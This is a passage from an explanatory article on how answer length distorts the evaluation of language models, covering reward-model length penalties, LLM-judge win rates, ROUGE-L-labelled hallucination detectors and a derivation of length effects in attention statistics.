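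Shinoda and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid this trade-off. For FsfairX, it avoided the trade-off largely because it changed very little. Accuracy rose by only 0.09 points where the better answer was shorter.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, and the result can again depend on how length is treated. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 on choices made by a reward model called GRM, and the trained model won 47.5% of these comparisons. When they added the length penalty to GRM, the trained model's answers were 28% shorter and won 40.2%. But its *length-controlled* win rate, which adjusts for differences in length, rose from 37.5% to 44.5%.

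Whether the penalty made the model better or worse therefore depended on the measure. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 Turbo rewards length for its own sake, because the shorter answers may have omitted useful information. Fein and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who separate how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. Testing which of these a judge responds to would require lengthening answers once with new information and once with padding.

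### Detectors of false statements

Answer length can also make a hallucination detector look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures, such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length, can match or beat elaborate detectors like *semantic entropy*. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary.

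Part of the problem lies in how researchers decide which answers are false. Many use ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference answer. If the answer has $n$ words, the reference has $k$, and they share $m$ words in the same order, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2m}{n + k}$$

Answers that score below 0.3 count as hallucinations. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails, even if it is correct. The labels therefore depend partly on length, and a detector can score well by flagging long answers. Repetition also lowers the score. "It is Paris" scores 0.5, but 0.29 when written twice.

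*The Illusion of Progress* therefore compares results when ROUGE-L is used to decide whether each answer is correct with results when GPT-4o mini is used instead. The figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance, for Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
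| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning between sampled answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | Variation in the internal vectors of sampled answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | How many dimensions the internal vectors occupy | 0.925 | 0.678 |

Effective rank had the best score under ROUGE-L and lost much of its advantage under the other labels. Answer length may be one reason. If the calculation uses the vectors of the answer's tokens, a longer answer can have a higher rank regardless of its content, because $n$ vectors can span at most $n$ dimensions.

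The largest performance drop given in the abstract is 45.9%, which is the figure for perplexity in this table. That percentage is calculated relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%, which still brings perplexity close to chance.

The new labels are better but not perfect. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and their judgements agreed more closely with GPT-4o mini's labels (0.723) than with ROUGE-L's (0.142). The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers.

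The detectors' scores also depended less on the choice of labels when Mistral and Llama saw five example answers first. For effective rank on Llama's answers, the average drop shrank from 16.7% to 4.2%. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that the examples made the answers' format more uniform. That would also make their lengths more similar, so length would be less useful as a shortcut.

Length may still be a sign of error, for instance if a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer. But a detector that relied on length would miss the short false answer "Lyon" and flag a detailed correct one. It could also stop working if users asked for brief answers.

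### How attention statistics encode length

Detectors that use attention weights can measure length by accident. In language models that write one token at a time, *causal masking* prevents each token from attending to later ones. Token $i$ therefore divides its attention among the first $i$ tokens, including itself. The weight it gives itself, $\alpha_{ii}$, lies on the diagonal of the table of attention weights.

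Suppose the relevance scores are independent random draws from the same distribution, so the head has no preference for any token. All $i$ weights then have the same expected value. Since they must sum to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{ii}] = \frac{1}{i}$$

The expected average of the diagonal over a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.58}{n}$$

which is about 0.29 for 10 tokens and 0.05 for 100. If false answers tend to be longer than true ones, this average will help to separate them, although the attention weights in the example are random.

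Dividing the log-determinant of an attention matrix by the number of tokens doesn't always remove the effect of length. Causal masking sets every weight above the diagonal to zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal weights. If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, this product is $1/n!$ for $n$ tokens. Its natural logarithm divided by $n$ is −1.5 for 10 tokens and −3.6 for 100.

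Real attention heads give some tokens more weight than others, but the average diagonal weight can still depend on answer length. If an attention sink at the first token takes 80% of the weight and the other tokens share the rest equally, the diagonal weight at token $i$ is $0.2/(i-1)$, which falls from 0.02 at token 11 to 0.002 at token 101. The answer's tokens can also attend to the prompt. If attention is instead spread evenly over all available tokens, the expected average over the answer's own tokens after a 50-token prompt is 0.018 for a 10-token answer and 0.011 for a 100-token one. The prompt shrinks the difference between short and long answers, but it also makes the average depend on prompt length.

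The derivation also suggests correcting for length by multiplying each diagonal weight by its position. The product, $i\,\alpha_{ii}$, has an expected value of 1 at every position when the scores are random. With the attention sink, it is 0.22 at token 11 and 0.20 at token 101, so most of the effect of length disappears. But a detector might also use how much the weights vary, which can change with length even if their average doesn't. It is safer to test on true and false answers that have the same number of tokens and follow prompts of the same length.
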